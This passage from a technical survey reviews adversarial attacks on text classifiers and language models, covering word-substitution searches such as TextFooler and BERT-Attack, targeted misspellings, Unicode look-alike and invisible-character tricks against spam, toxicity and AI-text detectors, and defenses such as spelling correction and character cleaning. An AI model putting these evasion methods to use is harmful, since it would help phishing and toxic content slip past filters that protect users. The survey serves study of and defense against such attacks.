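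Frias's explanation is that people usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but replace most of the words when they rephrase it. In the test material, reversals had a Jaccard index of about 0.72 with the original, while full rephrasings had only 0.06. A score that mostly tracks wording will therefore rank the reversals as closer to the original. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that had the same word overlap with the original, the two best encoders ranked a randomly chosen paraphrase closer to the original than a randomly chosen reversal 79% to 90% of the time, while the encoder in the deployed system did no better than chance.

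The study is small, with ten text pairs per condition and one labeller, but Cao's larger test also found encoders that capture negation only partly. Attacks that swap a few words mainly produce texts that overlap heavily with the original, so the choice of encoder probably matters a great deal for these attacks.

### Grammar and fluency

Researchers can run a grammar checker on a text before and after an attack and compare the number of errors. They usually use LanguageTool, an open-source program with thousands of hand-written rules for English. The strictest limit allows no new errors. Some attacks only require the new word to be the same part of speech as the old one.

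Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. For a text of N words,

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave word i after reading the words before it. The minimum is 1, for a text that the model could predict perfectly, and there is no maximum. If every word had a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50. An attack can limit the rise in perplexity or compare the probabilities of the old and new word directly.

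Grammar and fluency checks don't detect changes in meaning. Adding "not" to "The meeting is on Tuesday" reverses its meaning, but the result is still grammatical and fluent. The checks do catch replacements that are close in meaning but don't fit the sentence, such as a singular noun where a plural belongs.

### The limits that attacks use

TextAttack, the library in which Morris and colleagues rebuilt sixteen published attacks, gives default limits for each attack.

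| Measure | Range | Default limits in TextAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | 0 to the length of the longer text | At most 30 |
| Perturbation rate | 0 to 100% | At most 20%, 40% or 50% |
| BLEU, chrF, METEOR | 0 to 1 | Available, but none of the sixteen attacks limits them |
| Cosine between word vectors | −1 to 1 | At least 0.5, 0.75 or 0.8 |
| Cosine between sentence vectors | −1 to 1 | At least 0.2 in the loosest attack and 0.94 in the strictest |
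| Probability of the new word | 0 to 1 | In one attack, at most about 7.4 times less likely than the old word |

The same number can set very different limits, depending on the measure. The TextFooler attack requires a cosine of at least 0.5 between the vectors for the old and new words, while GeneticAttack allows a squared distance of at most 0.5. For vectors u and v of length 1, the squared distance equals 2 − 2 cos(u, v), so GeneticAttack's limit corresponds to a cosine of 0.75 and is much stricter. TextFooler also requires a sentence similarity of at least 0.84 on an angular scale that runs from 1 for identical directions to 0 for opposite ones, which is equivalent to a cosine of 0.88.

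How an attack applies a similarity limit can matter as much as the limit's value. TextAttack's version of TextFooler compares only a 15-word window around the change and skips the comparison if the text is shorter than that, so it would never check many text messages. It also compares each new version with the previous one instead of the original. Each step can turn the vector by up to 29 degrees, so after three steps it could in principle be almost at a right angle to the original. An edit limit of 30 also does little to constrain short texts, because 30 edits can turn any text of up to 30 characters into any other that short.

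A similarity threshold does not transfer from one encoder to another. Cao looked at sentence pairs that people had rated as having little or nothing in common. Most encoders gave these pairs similarities between 0.2 and 0.8, but one family gave them similarities between 0.6 and 1. A minimum of 0.6 would therefore exclude many unrelated pairs with most encoders, but almost none with that family.

### Checking the limits against human judgment

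Morris and colleagues proposed four kinds of constraint so that researchers could say which ones an attack is supposed to meet. They illustrated the constraints with a line from Shakespeare, "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

| Constraint | What it requires | A version that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | The meaning stays the same | "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?" |
| Grammaticality | The changes introduce no grammatical errors | "Shall I compares thee to a summer's day?" |
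| Overlap | The characters stay mostly the same | A version full of misspellings and symbols |
| Non-suspicion | The text doesn't look altered | "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" |

Not every attack needs all four. An attacker who is willing to misspell words will care more about overlap than grammar. What looks suspicious also depends on the setting. A sentence that seems normal in a young child's homework could look strange in an academic paper.

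They then tested whether two well-known attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, met their intended constraints. TextFooler changed "perfect" to "spotless" in the earlier film-review example. GeneticAttack keeps a population of altered texts and repeatedly combines the most successful ones. Both replace words with near-synonyms and had high reported success rates. The texts were film reviews from IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes and business reviews from Yelp.

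Morris and colleagues had ten online workers rate each of 100 altered texts for every combination of attack and dataset. The workers saw each text beside its original and scored from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. The researchers required an average of 4 ("agree"), but TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70. Earlier studies had often asked how "similar" two texts were, which favors these attacks because people tend to call sentences similar when they share most of their words. In one case, TextFooler changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable" in a negative review. The classifier then labelled the review positive, which is arguably a reasonable reading of the new text.

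LanguageTool found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's. According to the paper's abstract, 38% of alterations overall introduce errors. The introduction reports a separate measure, the total number of errors, which was 39% higher in the altered texts than in the originals. Some were errors that people rarely make, such as "we wanting".

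To test whether altered text looks suspicious, Morris and colleagues mixed original film reviews with TextFooler's versions and asked workers which ones a computer had altered. The workers were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They identified 57% of the altered reviews and wrongly suspected 19% of the originals. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) tested a wider range of attacks and found similar shares, 60% of altered texts and 21% of originals. Tonni and colleagues mistakenly cite Morris and colleagues' 69.2% as the share of altered texts that people found suspicious.

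Morris and colleagues then looked for limits that people would agree with. Workers rated whether replacing one word with another generally preserves the meaning of a sentence, and from their answers the researchers chose a minimum cosine of 0.9 for word replacements. Keeping that limit, they generated texts at five sentence similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and had workers rate 100 texts at each. At 0.98, workers agreed on average that the meaning was the same. This threshold applies to a BERT encoder trained to judge similarity, so it can't be compared directly with TextFooler's original limit. The researchers added both limits and a rule against new grammatical errors to TextFooler, then ran the attack again.

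| | IMDB | Yelp | Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning preserved (1 to 5), original limits | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 |
| Meaning preserved, adjusted limits | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 |
| Attack success rate, original limits | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% |
| Attack success rate, adjusted limits | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% |

The attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20% on every dataset, including two others that test whether one sentence follows from another. Workers also found the new texts harder to spot and were right 58.8% of the time. The limit on word vectors caused most of the drop in success. Without it, the attack succeeded on 53% to 87% of texts, depending on the dataset. Removing the limit on sentence vectors instead raised the success rate to between 23% and 45%, and removing the grammar rule made almost no difference.

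These results suggest that much of the reported weakness of text classifiers came from counting altered texts as successful attacks even when their meaning had changed. Classifiers may still be vulnerable to attacks that preserve meaning, because both attacks tested could only replace single words, and the adjusted limits also reject some texts that people would accept. A spammer might also be satisfied with a text rated below 4 if the recipient can still follow the message.

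Morris and colleagues also used their framework to compare the search methods of TextFooler and GeneticAttack. TextFooler's reported success rate was higher, but its limits were looser. When they gave both search methods TextFooler's limits, GeneticAttack's succeeded on 95.0% of texts and TextFooler's on 91.1%. With the adjusted limits, the rates were 12.0% and 10.6%. TextFooler's apparent advantage had therefore come from its looser limits. However, its search needed far fewer queries, with 77 per text under the original limits, compared with more than 3,200 for GeneticAttack's.

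The rules an attack follows also affect which messages seem easiest to disguise. In *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks*, Raina and Gales (2023) looked for the smallest change that alters each text's label, measured by the attack's own distance, such as 1 minus the cosine between the sentence vectors. They ranked the same texts by this minimum for TextFooler and for BAE, an attack that gets its replacement words from a language model. The correlation between the two rankings was below 0.2 for every classifier and dataset. Raina and Gales attribute this mainly to the attacks permitting different replacements, though the attacks' distance measures also differ. A minimum distance therefore depends on the attack's rules as well as on the message and the classifier.

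### Improving the measures

Herel and colleagues argue that raising the thresholds leaves the underlying problem in place, and that a better encoder could preserve meaning while rejecting fewer usable texts. Their encoder averages the vectors from seven small classifiers trained on labelled data such as reviews and emotions. Because "good" and "bad" lead to different labels in such data, their vectors end up further apart. The similarity between the "good" and "bad" movie sentences falls from 0.90 to 0.63, while "good" and "tasty" score 0.95.

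They put the encoder into TextFooler and had five people check whether the altered texts kept their meaning. On Rotten Tomatoes, the share of attacks that both fooled the classifier and passed this check rose from 42% with the Universal Sentence Encoder to 61% with this encoder. On Yelp it rose from 7% to 37%. One of the seven classifiers was trained on Yelp reviews, which may be why the gain was largest there. On two collections of tweets, the share rose by a factor of 1.5 to 1.7.

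Cao's method keeps the existing encoder and changes how much each number in its vectors counts. A cosine is a sum with one term for each dimension, so it is possible to measure how much each dimension helps paraphrases score above negations. If v is a dimension's average contribution, rescaled so that the largest is 1, the dimension's weight is proportional to exp(a × v). The constant a sets how strongly the method favors the helpful dimensions. Cao tested this on a harder task, finding the one correct paraphrase among three sentences with negations and antonyms. With 200 training examples, average accuracy rose from 59% to 74%. The best encoder, built on a large language model, improved from 82% to 87%.

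Such repairs need testing on texts from a different source. Frias fitted a combination of the cosine and the Jaccard index to one set of texts, then tested it on two others. It was 75% accurate on one but 53% accurate, close to chance, on the other, which was written in a separate session without access to the rest of the material. A model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another showed a similar drop. The relationship between wording and meaning differed between the two test sets, and it could easily also differ between film reviews and phishing emails.

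Some recent work uses a large language model to judge directly how close two texts are in meaning. In *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), the judge scores similarity from 1 to 10 and the researchers set the minimum. A higher minimum keeps the text closer to the original but lowers the success rate, because the attack has only a limited number of rounds to meet it. *perturber* (2026), a tool for generating altered texts, pairs a language model's verdict on meaning with normalized edit distance, so that a text can't score well just because it has hardly changed. On 313 pairs, the judge's verdicts had a correlation of 0.57 with the cosine between sentence vectors and −0.37 with edit distance. The paper calls the verdicts and edit distance nearly independent, but −0.37 seems too strong a correlation for that description. Neither correlation measures how often the judge agrees with people.

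Constraints can also come from human ratings. In *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) had people rate how suspicious altered film reviews were on a scale from 1 to 5. They then trained a model to predict these ratings and used it inside an attack to produce less suspicious sentences.

In their later study, Tonni and colleagues showed people both the original and the altered text, with the changed words highlighted, and asked how close the two were, from 1 for "very close" to 5 for "very different". TextFooler's versions of 1,800 customer reviews averaged 2.82. Versions that changed a name, such as that of a person, place or company, were rated less close to the original, at 3.12. The researchers then barred the attack from changing names, using word forms that didn't fit or replacing English words with foreign ones.

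They applied the rules to the 449 worst-rated texts, and 247 of the new versions got a better rating. Replacing only those lowered the overall average to 2.54. Part of that improvement is probably an artifact. Raters often disagreed, so some of these texts would have scored better the second time even without changes. The average also leaves out the new versions that did no better. The three kinds of change explained less than 1% of the variation in the original ratings, so most of what makes an altered text seem close or distant to a reader must be something else.

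## Changes to characters and their encoding

The attacks that Morris and colleagues tested replace whole words, but an attacker can also change letters within words. Someone who sees "natuee" in a film review will usually read it as "nature", while a classifier may fail to recognize the word. Other changes affect only the codes the computer stores for each character, so the reader sees nothing unusual.

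### How one wrong letter changes the input

The language model BERT has a fixed vocabulary of words and pieces of words. A word in the vocabulary becomes a single token. For any other word, the tokenizer takes the longest piece that matches the beginning of the word, then the longest piece that matches the beginning of what remains, and so on. Kumar, Makhija and Gupta (2020), in *Noisy Text Data*, traced this process on a sentence about "human nature":

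| Word in the text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| nature | nature |
| natuee | nat + ue + e |
| rather | rather |
| rathee | rat + hee |
| communicates | communicate + s |

Splitting "communicates" into pieces does little harm, because the pieces still carry the word's meaning. BERT learned its vector for "nature" from the many sentences that contain the word. Misspelling it as "natuee" replaces that vector with three vectors learned from other words, for pieces that have nothing to do with nature.

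A filter that adds up word weights leaves a misspelled word out of the sum. Neural classifiers with a vocabulary of whole words replace every word outside it with the same "unknown" token.

*LiteToken* (2026) points out that the pieces of a misspelled word are often rare tokens, which a model has had little training on. *BPE-Dropout* (2019) describes a related problem. A standard tokenizer always splits a given word the same way, so common letter sequences mostly appear in training inside larger tokens and seldom on their own. Varying the splits at random during training made models more robust to misspellings.

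Kumar and colleagues replaced random characters in IMDB film reviews with neighboring characters on the keyboard. BERT's F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) fell from 0.93 to 0.79 when 5% of characters were wrong and to 0.62 at 10%, even though the model had trained on equally noisy text. An attacker who chooses which word to misspell needs far fewer typos. In *Adv-BERT* (2020), a single typo in the most informative word of each film-review sentence lowered accuracy from 92.9% to 69.0%, while a typo in the least informative word lowered it only to 91.7%.

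### Attacks that misspell words

The first widely used attacks of this kind date from 2018 and 2019. DeepWordBug, which Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) presented in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, is a score-based attack that ranks the words of a text by importance and misspells the top ones. Two of its rankings compare the scores of partial texts:

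head score of word i = F(words 1 to i) − F(words 1 to i−1)

tail score of word i = F(words i to n) − F(words i+1 to n)

Here F is the classifier's score for the text's original label. In "We really enjoyed the garden", the head score of "enjoyed" is the score for "We really enjoyed" minus the score for "We really". Its tail score is the score for "enjoyed the garden" minus the score for "the garden". A third ranking is based on how much the score falls when each word is replaced with the "unknown" token. For all of them, the number of queries grows only in proportion to the text's length.

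DeepWordBug then swaps two neighboring letters in each chosen word, or substitutes, deletes or inserts one, up to a total edit distance of 30. The published algorithm keeps editing until it reaches this limit, without checking whether the label has already changed, so it isn't a minimum-distance attack. On eight datasets, the attack with the best ranking reduced accuracy by an average of 68% for a word-based network and 48% for a character-based network. Misspelling random words reduced it by only 7% and 11%, respectively.

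One of the datasets consists of emails from the company Enron, mixed with spam. Changing about 30 of 190 words per email reduced the word-based network's accuracy on this dataset from 96.4% to 25.8%. Accuracy counts both missed spam and blocked legitimate email, so this drop doesn't show how much more spam would get through. About 70% of the "unknown" tokens in the dataset occur in spam, so a misspelled word tends to make an email look more like spam. Gao and colleagues concluded that their attack works better at getting legitimate email blocked, which doesn't help a spammer. The same bias probably explains why random misspellings, which did little harm on most other datasets, reduced the spam classifier's accuracy by 30%.

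*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) changes fewer words. When it can see only scores, it first submits each sentence separately to find the ones that matter most, then deletes one word at a time to rank the words within them. For each word it tries five changes:

- inserting a space into a short word
- deleting a letter
- swapping two neighboring letters
- replacing a character with one that looks similar, such as the letter "o" with a zero, or with a neighboring key
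- replacing the whole word with a near neighbor in a space of word vectors

The attack keeps the change that lowers the score most and stops once the label changes. It also stops, unsuccessfully, if the sentence similarity to the original falls to 0.8. On film reviews, it succeeded against Microsoft's and Amazon's sentiment services every time and against Google's 70.1% of the time, changing 1.2% to 5.7% of the words. Against five detectors of toxic comments, its success rate ranged from 58% to 82%. These results are for the services as they were in 2018, and the companies told Li and colleagues that they would fix the problem.

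TextBugger's changes had little effect on how people labeled the texts. Online workers gave 94.9% of the altered texts their original label, compared with 95.5% of unaltered texts. When asked to mark anything suspicious, they found 30% of the errors that TextBugger had added and 38% of those that were already there, so ordinary typos evidently make deliberate ones somewhat harder to notice.

Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, set the tightest limits on edits. Their attack makes one or two edits per sentence, never changes a word's first or last letter, and skips function words and words of fewer than four letters. It tries every permitted edit and keeps the most damaging one, then repeats the search on the remaining words if a second edit is allowed. One edit lowered BERT's accuracy on film-review sentences from 90.3% to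 45.8%, and two lowered it to 24.6%. In a small check, human readers identified the original sentiment in 48 of 50 altered reviews and 49 of 50 unaltered ones.

Pruthi and colleagues found that deliberately chosen edits harmed a character-based network more than a word-based one. After one edit, accuracy fell from 70.3% to 32.6% for the character-based network and from 79.2% to 58.6% for the word-based one. One might expect models that read single characters or pieces of words to cope better, since most of a misspelled word is still there. *Char2Subword* (Aguilar, McCann and colleagues, 2020) describes pure character models as robust to misspellings.

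Their explanation is that these models give the attacker more options. Under their rules, "nature" has three possible swaps, four deletions and 126 different insertions of a lowercase letter. A word-based classifier turns nearly all of these versions into the same "unknown" token, so the attacker gains almost nothing by trying more than one. A model that reads characters or word pieces receives a different input for almost every version, and the attacker can pick the most damaging one. The results for BERT fit this explanation, as accuracy after one edit fell with the number of options, from 64.1% for swaps to 59.2% for deletions and 46.2% for insertions.

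### Correcting the spelling

The obvious defense is to run a spell-checker on the text before classifying it. Gao and colleagues tried this on news articles that a network had originally sorted into four topics with 88.5% accuracy.

| Change to each chosen word | Accuracy without correction | Accuracy with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Insert one letter | 12.3% | 82.1% |
| Swap two letters | 14.8% | 77.3% |
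| Substitute one letter | 12.3% | 74.9% |
| Delete one letter | 14.1% | 62.4% |
| Substitute two letters | 11.9% | 54.5% |
| Delete two letters | 14.3% | 33.7% |

Spelling correction works well for light misspellings but poorly when two letters are missing, and it takes a lot of computing time. Microsoft's spell-checker reduced TextBugger's success rate on film reviews from 70–100% to 21–32% across the five services tested. It corrected fewer than 10% of the whole-word replacements, which are usually real words.

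Pruthi and colleagues trained a network to recognize each word from its first letter, its last letter, the letters in between regardless of order, and the neighboring words. Swapping the inner letters therefore has no effect. If the network can't identify a word, it passes a neutral word such as "a" to the classifier. This defense raised BERT's accuracy after one edit from 45.8% to 75.0%, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered sentences from 90.3% to 88.3%. On a second task, judging whether two sentences are paraphrases, accuracy on unaltered sentences fell further, from 89.0% to 84.0%, because the network replaced some correctly spelled names. That could be a serious drawback in a phishing filter, where the name of an impersonated company is evidence.

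A more accurate corrector isn't necessarily a better defense. When Pruthi and colleagues added a second, larger recognition model for words the first couldn't identify, the share of wrong words fell from 10.6% to 6.9%, but BERT's accuracy under attack also fell, from 75.0% to 73.0%. The larger model turned different misspellings of a word into different guesses, which again gave the attacker more to choose from. They call this tendency sensitivity and measure it as the number of different inputs the classifier receives divided by the number of misspellings tried.

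Two studies of adversarial training reported very different results, probably because they tested it differently. Li and colleagues reported that it cut TextBugger's success rate from 80–95% to 11–28%, but they counted how many already altered texts still fooled the retrained classifier. Pruthi and colleagues let the attack search again, and found that adversarial training raised BERT's accuracy after one edit only from 45.8% to 47.0%. Lowd and Meek's retrained spam filters had the same advantage as Li and colleagues' classifier when the spammer kept using an old word list.

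Google's RETVec is a typo-resistant way of turning words into numbers without a vocabulary. It writes each character of a word, up to 16 of them, as a 24-digit binary number, and a small network compresses the resulting 384 digits into a vector of 256 numbers. In *RETVec*, Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained that network on words from 157 languages, with random typos in up to a quarter of a word's characters, so that different spellings of the same word get similar vectors.

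The researchers then ran DeepWordBug, TextBugger and Pruthi and colleagues' attack on news classifiers that differed only in how they turned text into numbers. The average success rate was 71.3% with SentencePiece, a common tokenizer that uses word pieces, and 44.8% with RETVec. Leaving out RETVec's small network raised the rate only to 45.6%, so most of the improvement came from the character encoding. Deleted letters remained the hardest typos for RETVec.

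Bursztein and colleagues also tested RETVec in a version of one of Google's spam models, using internal data. At a false positive rate of 0.80%, RETVec raised the share of spam detected by about 0.51 percentage points. The increase is small because the older version missed only about 1.3% of spam, and RETVec caught 38% of that. That 38% is probably the improvement Google announced for Gmail, which would make the announced figure a share of missed spam, not of all spam.

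### Changes that the reader cannot see

Computers store text as a sequence of numbered characters, and the Unicode standard assigns the numbers. Unicode covers nearly all of the world's writing systems, so it contains many letters that look alike and many characters that only control how text appears. *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) sorts the attacks that exploit these characters into four classes.

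| Class | What the attacker changes | What the classifier receives |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | Adds characters that take up no space on the screen | Unknown tokens, or a word broken into pieces |
| Look-alikes (homoglyphs) | Replaces a letter with one from another alphabet that looks the same | A rare or unknown token in place of the word |
| Reordering | Stores letters in a different order, with controls that make them appear in the right order | The letters in the stored order |
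| Deletion | Adds extra letters, each followed by a control that erases it from view | The extra letters as well as the original ones |

Imperceptible character changes make edit distance a poor guide to what a reader notices. If an attacker replaces one letter of "garden" with an identical-looking character, the reader sees no difference, but the edit distance is 1, the same as for the obvious misspelling "gerden". A single reordering in the experiments of Boucher and colleagues added ten control characters, so its edit distance is at least 10. An attack limited to 30 edits could make at most three such reorderings, even though a reader wouldn't notice a hundred. Sentence encoders also process the stored characters, so they may measure a difference in meaning between two texts that look identical. Boucher and colleagues therefore define an imperceptible change by what appears on the screen.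 One measure they suggest is the largest difference between the pixels of the two rendered texts.

Their attack improves 32 candidate versions of a text over up to ten rounds, using a few hundred queries. They tried it on eight systems from Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM and Hugging Face, with up to five changes per text. Look-alike characters, reordering and deletion each reduced the performance of IBM's toxic-comment detector, by as much as 75%. Invisible characters had no effect on this detector or on two other models, one that finds names in text and one that recognizes emotions. Boucher and colleagues suggest that these models' tokenizers discard the characters or that the models' training data contained them.

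They also attacked a Facebook model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another, trying to force each of its three possible labels in turn. One of the three is the correct label, so the attack succeeds about a third of the time without changing anything. With five changes, it succeeded up to 80.0% of the time when the attackers could see the model's scores and 79.6% when they could see only the label, so hiding the scores would have protected this model very little.

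Deletion is the least practical of the four classes because most systems omit erased text when someone copies a message. Salman and colleagues tested only invisible characters and look-alikes on text messages.

Look-alike characters still work against some trained classifiers. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested a detector of AI-written text built on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. Replacing 5% of a text's characters, about 15 letters, with look-alikes got 13% of the texts past the detector. Replacing 20% got 41% of them through, and replacing more made no further difference.

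### Cleaning the text and its costs

In principle, a program can undo all of these changes before the message reaches the classifier. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested a three-step cleaning procedure on nine detectors of AI-written text. The procedure removes invisible characters, replaces look-alikes using a table of 47 pairs, and applies Unicode normalization, which converts variants of a character, such as extra-wide letters, to a standard form. Each step repairs only one kind of change, but together they restored both the text and the detection. The paper reasonably concludes that a high success rate for such attacks often shows only that nobody cleaned the text.

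*Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection* (2026), a study of filters for phishing by text message, recommends normalization against look-alikes but leaves testing it to future work. Normalization alone wouldn't help with letters from other alphabets, because Unicode treats a Cyrillic letter and its Latin look-alike as different characters with no standard form in common. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), which presents another detector of AI-written text, therefore uses a separate table of look-alikes.

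A longer table isn't always better. In a comparison in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Unicode's own list of easily confused characters removed 98.0% of the substituted characters, while the 47-pair table removed only 61.8%. Yet the full Unicode list failed to restore detection, and it made four of the nine detectors falsely flag more human-written text, which the short table did not. These extra false flags probably occur because the full list maps many different characters to the same letter and so also changes text that nobody has tampered with.

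The timing of the cleaning also matters. An earlier version of *DeBERTa-ConPara* cleaned both the training texts and the texts it had to classify. The later version cleans only the texts it has to classify, because cleaning the training texts had removed the altered examples that the classifier could learn from.

Cleaning rules designed for English can damage other languages. *DeBERTa-ConPara* strips accents, which would turn the Polish word *sąd* ("court") into *sad* ("orchard"). Removing invisible characters would damage Persian spelling, which uses one inside many ordinary words, and could disrupt the display of texts that mix Hebrew or Arabic with English, which may need direction controls. A table that turns Cyrillic letters into Latin ones would ruin normal Russian text, so a multilingual filter would have to restrict it, for example to words that mix two alphabets.

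*Baszta* (2026), a classifier of harmful Polish text, has cleaning rules adapted to the language. They replace look-alike characters, repair spaced-out words, collapse repeated letters and turn digits back into letters, but leave web addresses, email addresses and numbers alone. Six kinds of alteration lowered the classifier's average F1 score from 0.496 to 0.405, and cleaning recovered 0.069 of the 0.091 lost. Cleaning also reduced the share of decisions changed by the alterations from 8.7% to 3.0%, and to zero for look-alikes. The rules don't restore missing accents, which would require guessing whether *sad* means "orchard" or is *sąd* ("court") with its accent missing.

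Another approach is to have the classifier work from what the reader sees. Boucher and colleagues converted each text to an image, read it back with optical character recognition, and passed the result to a translation system. This stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reordering or deletion, and most of those that used look-alikes. However, the recognition software sometimes misread unaltered text, which lowered the quality of ordinary translations by 6.2%. They had also tuned the software to the font used in the images, and they did not test the method on a spam filter, where it would have to process every message. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) takes a less drastic approach, basing each character's vector on its appearance so that look-alikes have similar vectors.

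Most tests of these defenses use texts that the researchers altered themselves. *BitAbuse* (2025) warns that a defense may then look good only because it suits the researchers' own rules for replacing letters, and offers a collection of real phishing texts with look-alike characters instead. Boucher and colleagues also suggest that a system could warn when it finds deletion or direction controls in a message. For a spam filter, a warning may be more useful than silently removing the controls, since legitimate senders have little reason to put deletion controls in an email.

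## Word substitutions found by querying the classifier

Spelling correction and character cleaning don't help when an attacker replaces a word with another real word. The number of possible combinations makes it hard for the attacker to find the right replacements. A message with ten replaceable words and five options for each, counting the original word, has 5¹⁰ or about 9.8 million possible versions. Many attacks consider 50 synonyms per word, which raises the total to about 10¹⁷. Submitting all of them at a thousand queries per second would take nearly four million years. Attacks therefore rely on heuristics, rules that usually find a good solution quickly but don't guarantee the best one.

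### TextFooler step by step

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, presented TextFooler, the score-based attack that most later work uses for comparison. It first deletes each word in turn to see how much the classifier relies on it:

importance of word i = F(x) − F(x without word i)

F is the classifier's score for the text's original label. If deleting a word changes the label, the attack adds the rise in the new label's score, which moves that word up the ranking. It then removes function words such as "the" from the ranking.

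Suppose a classifier sorts a library's notices into "event" and "other", and gives the sentence "The library hosts a brilliant concert on Friday" a score of 0.92 for "event". The label changes when this score falls below 0.5. (All scores and similarities in this example are invented.)

| Deleted word | Score without it | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| concert | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| hosts | 0.78 | 0.14 |
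| Friday | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| brilliant | 0.87 | 0.05 |
| library | 0.90 | 0.02 |

The attack starts with "concert". It looks up the 50 nearest words in the counter-fitted vectors, keeping only those with a cosine above 0.7, and discards any that are a different part of speech. It then puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and discards those that lower the sentence similarity too much. With a minimum similarity of 0.84, the result might look like this:

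| Candidate for "concert" | Same part of speech | Sentence similarity | Score for "event" |
|---|---|---|---|
| recital | Yes | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| performance | Yes | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| gig | Yes | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| orchestra | Yes | 0.79 | Not submitted |
| concerted | No | Not checked | Not submitted |

No candidate flips the label, so the attack keeps the one with the lowest score, "gig", and moves on to "hosts". With "gig" in place, "presents" gives a score of 0.47 and a similarity of 0.90, while "stages" gives 0.41 and 0.87. Both flip the label, so the attack now selects for highest similarity instead of lowest score, chooses "presents" and stops. The final text is "The library presents a brilliant gig on Friday", with two of eight words changed after 14 queries.

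Jin and colleagues tested how much each step of their attack contributes. The full attack reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy on news articles to 12.5%, while replacing the same share of words, selected at random, reduced it only to 80.8%. Removing the sentence similarity check made the attack easier but the replacements worse. In a review that called animated faces "expressive", the full attack replaced that word with "affective", while the version without the check replaced it with "diction".

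One of their tasks, distinguishing fake news from real news, resembles a security problem. TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on it from 97.8% to 19.3%, using an average of 4,403 queries per article. However, Jin and colleagues found it easy to make a real article look fake to the classifier and much harder to make a fake one look real. Someone spreading false stories needs to do the latter, so the overall figure overstates the danger, as it did in Gao and colleagues' test on spam.

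### Other ways to search and to choose words

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) introduced a genetic attack that, unlike TextFooler, can reconsider its replacements. It keeps 60 altered versions of the text at a time. In each of up to 20 rounds, it picks pairs of versions, favoring those with the best scores, and combines each pair by taking every word at random from one or the other. It then makes one further replacement, after a language model removes candidate words that don't fit the surrounding text.

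On film reviews, the attack succeeded 97% of the time and changed 14.7% of the words. A simpler version that applied the same replacements one after another succeeded 52% of the time and changed 19%. Readers gave the altered reviews their original label 92.3% of the time. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) also uses genetic search, both to fool the classifier and to stay close to the original.

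PWWS, which Shuhuai Ren and colleagues published in 2019, takes synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning. It finds each word's most damaging synonym before it decides which word to change first. A word's priority is

priority of word i = (fall in score from its best synonym) × e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(sₙ))

where sᵢ is the fall in score when an "unknown" token replaces the word.

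Suppose that replacing "brilliant" with "splendid" would by itself lower the library notice's score to 0.44. TextFooler never tests this substitution, because deleting "brilliant" has little effect and the attack succeeds before reaching that word. PWWS would try it first. If the s values equal the importances in the table, "brilliant" gets 0.48 × e^0.05 ≈ 0.50 and "concert" gets 0.34 × e^0.31 ≈ 0.46, before dividing by the same total. PWWS would then flip the label with one change instead of two, but it must first submit every synonym of every word to the classifier.

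WordNet lists synonyms for every sense of a word, and PWWS has no sentence encoder to reject those that don't fit the context. *SemAttack* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "use", whose WordNet synonyms include "exploitation" for the noun and "practice" for the verb.

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses a language model to generate candidate substitutes based on the whole sentence. It gives the model the original text with no word hidden and takes the most probable words at each position. If "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", the model might just as easily predict "dog". One pass through the model produces the candidates for the entire text.

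The table shows their results against BERT classifiers that were originally 90.9% accurate on IMDB reviews and 94.2% accurate on AG News, a collection of short news articles on four topics. The genetic attack's IMDB figures come from only 50 reviews.

| Attack | Accuracy left (IMDB) | Words changed | Queries | Accuracy left (AG News) | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack | 45.7% | 4.9% | 6,493 | 51% | 16.9% | 3,495 |
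| TextFooler | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| BERT-Attack | 11.4% | 4.4% | 454 | 10.6% | 15.4% | 213 |

BERT-Attack does best on every measure here, but it chooses replacements that are likely in the sentence, and these can differ in meaning from the original word. It removes known antonyms only when it targets sentiment classifiers. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, it changed "Some rooms have balconies" to "Many rooms have balconies". Human accuracy on that task fell from 90% on the original texts to 70% on the altered ones, so part of the attack's success there came from changing the correct answer. On film reviews, human accuracy fell only from 91% to 85%.

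BAE (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) hides a word and generates replacements with a language model, then uses a sentence encoder to reject those that change the meaning too much. It can also insert words. Its results usually read better than TextFooler's. From "This film offers many delights and surprises", TextFooler produced "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises", while BAE's replacement mode produced "This movie offers enough delights and surprises".

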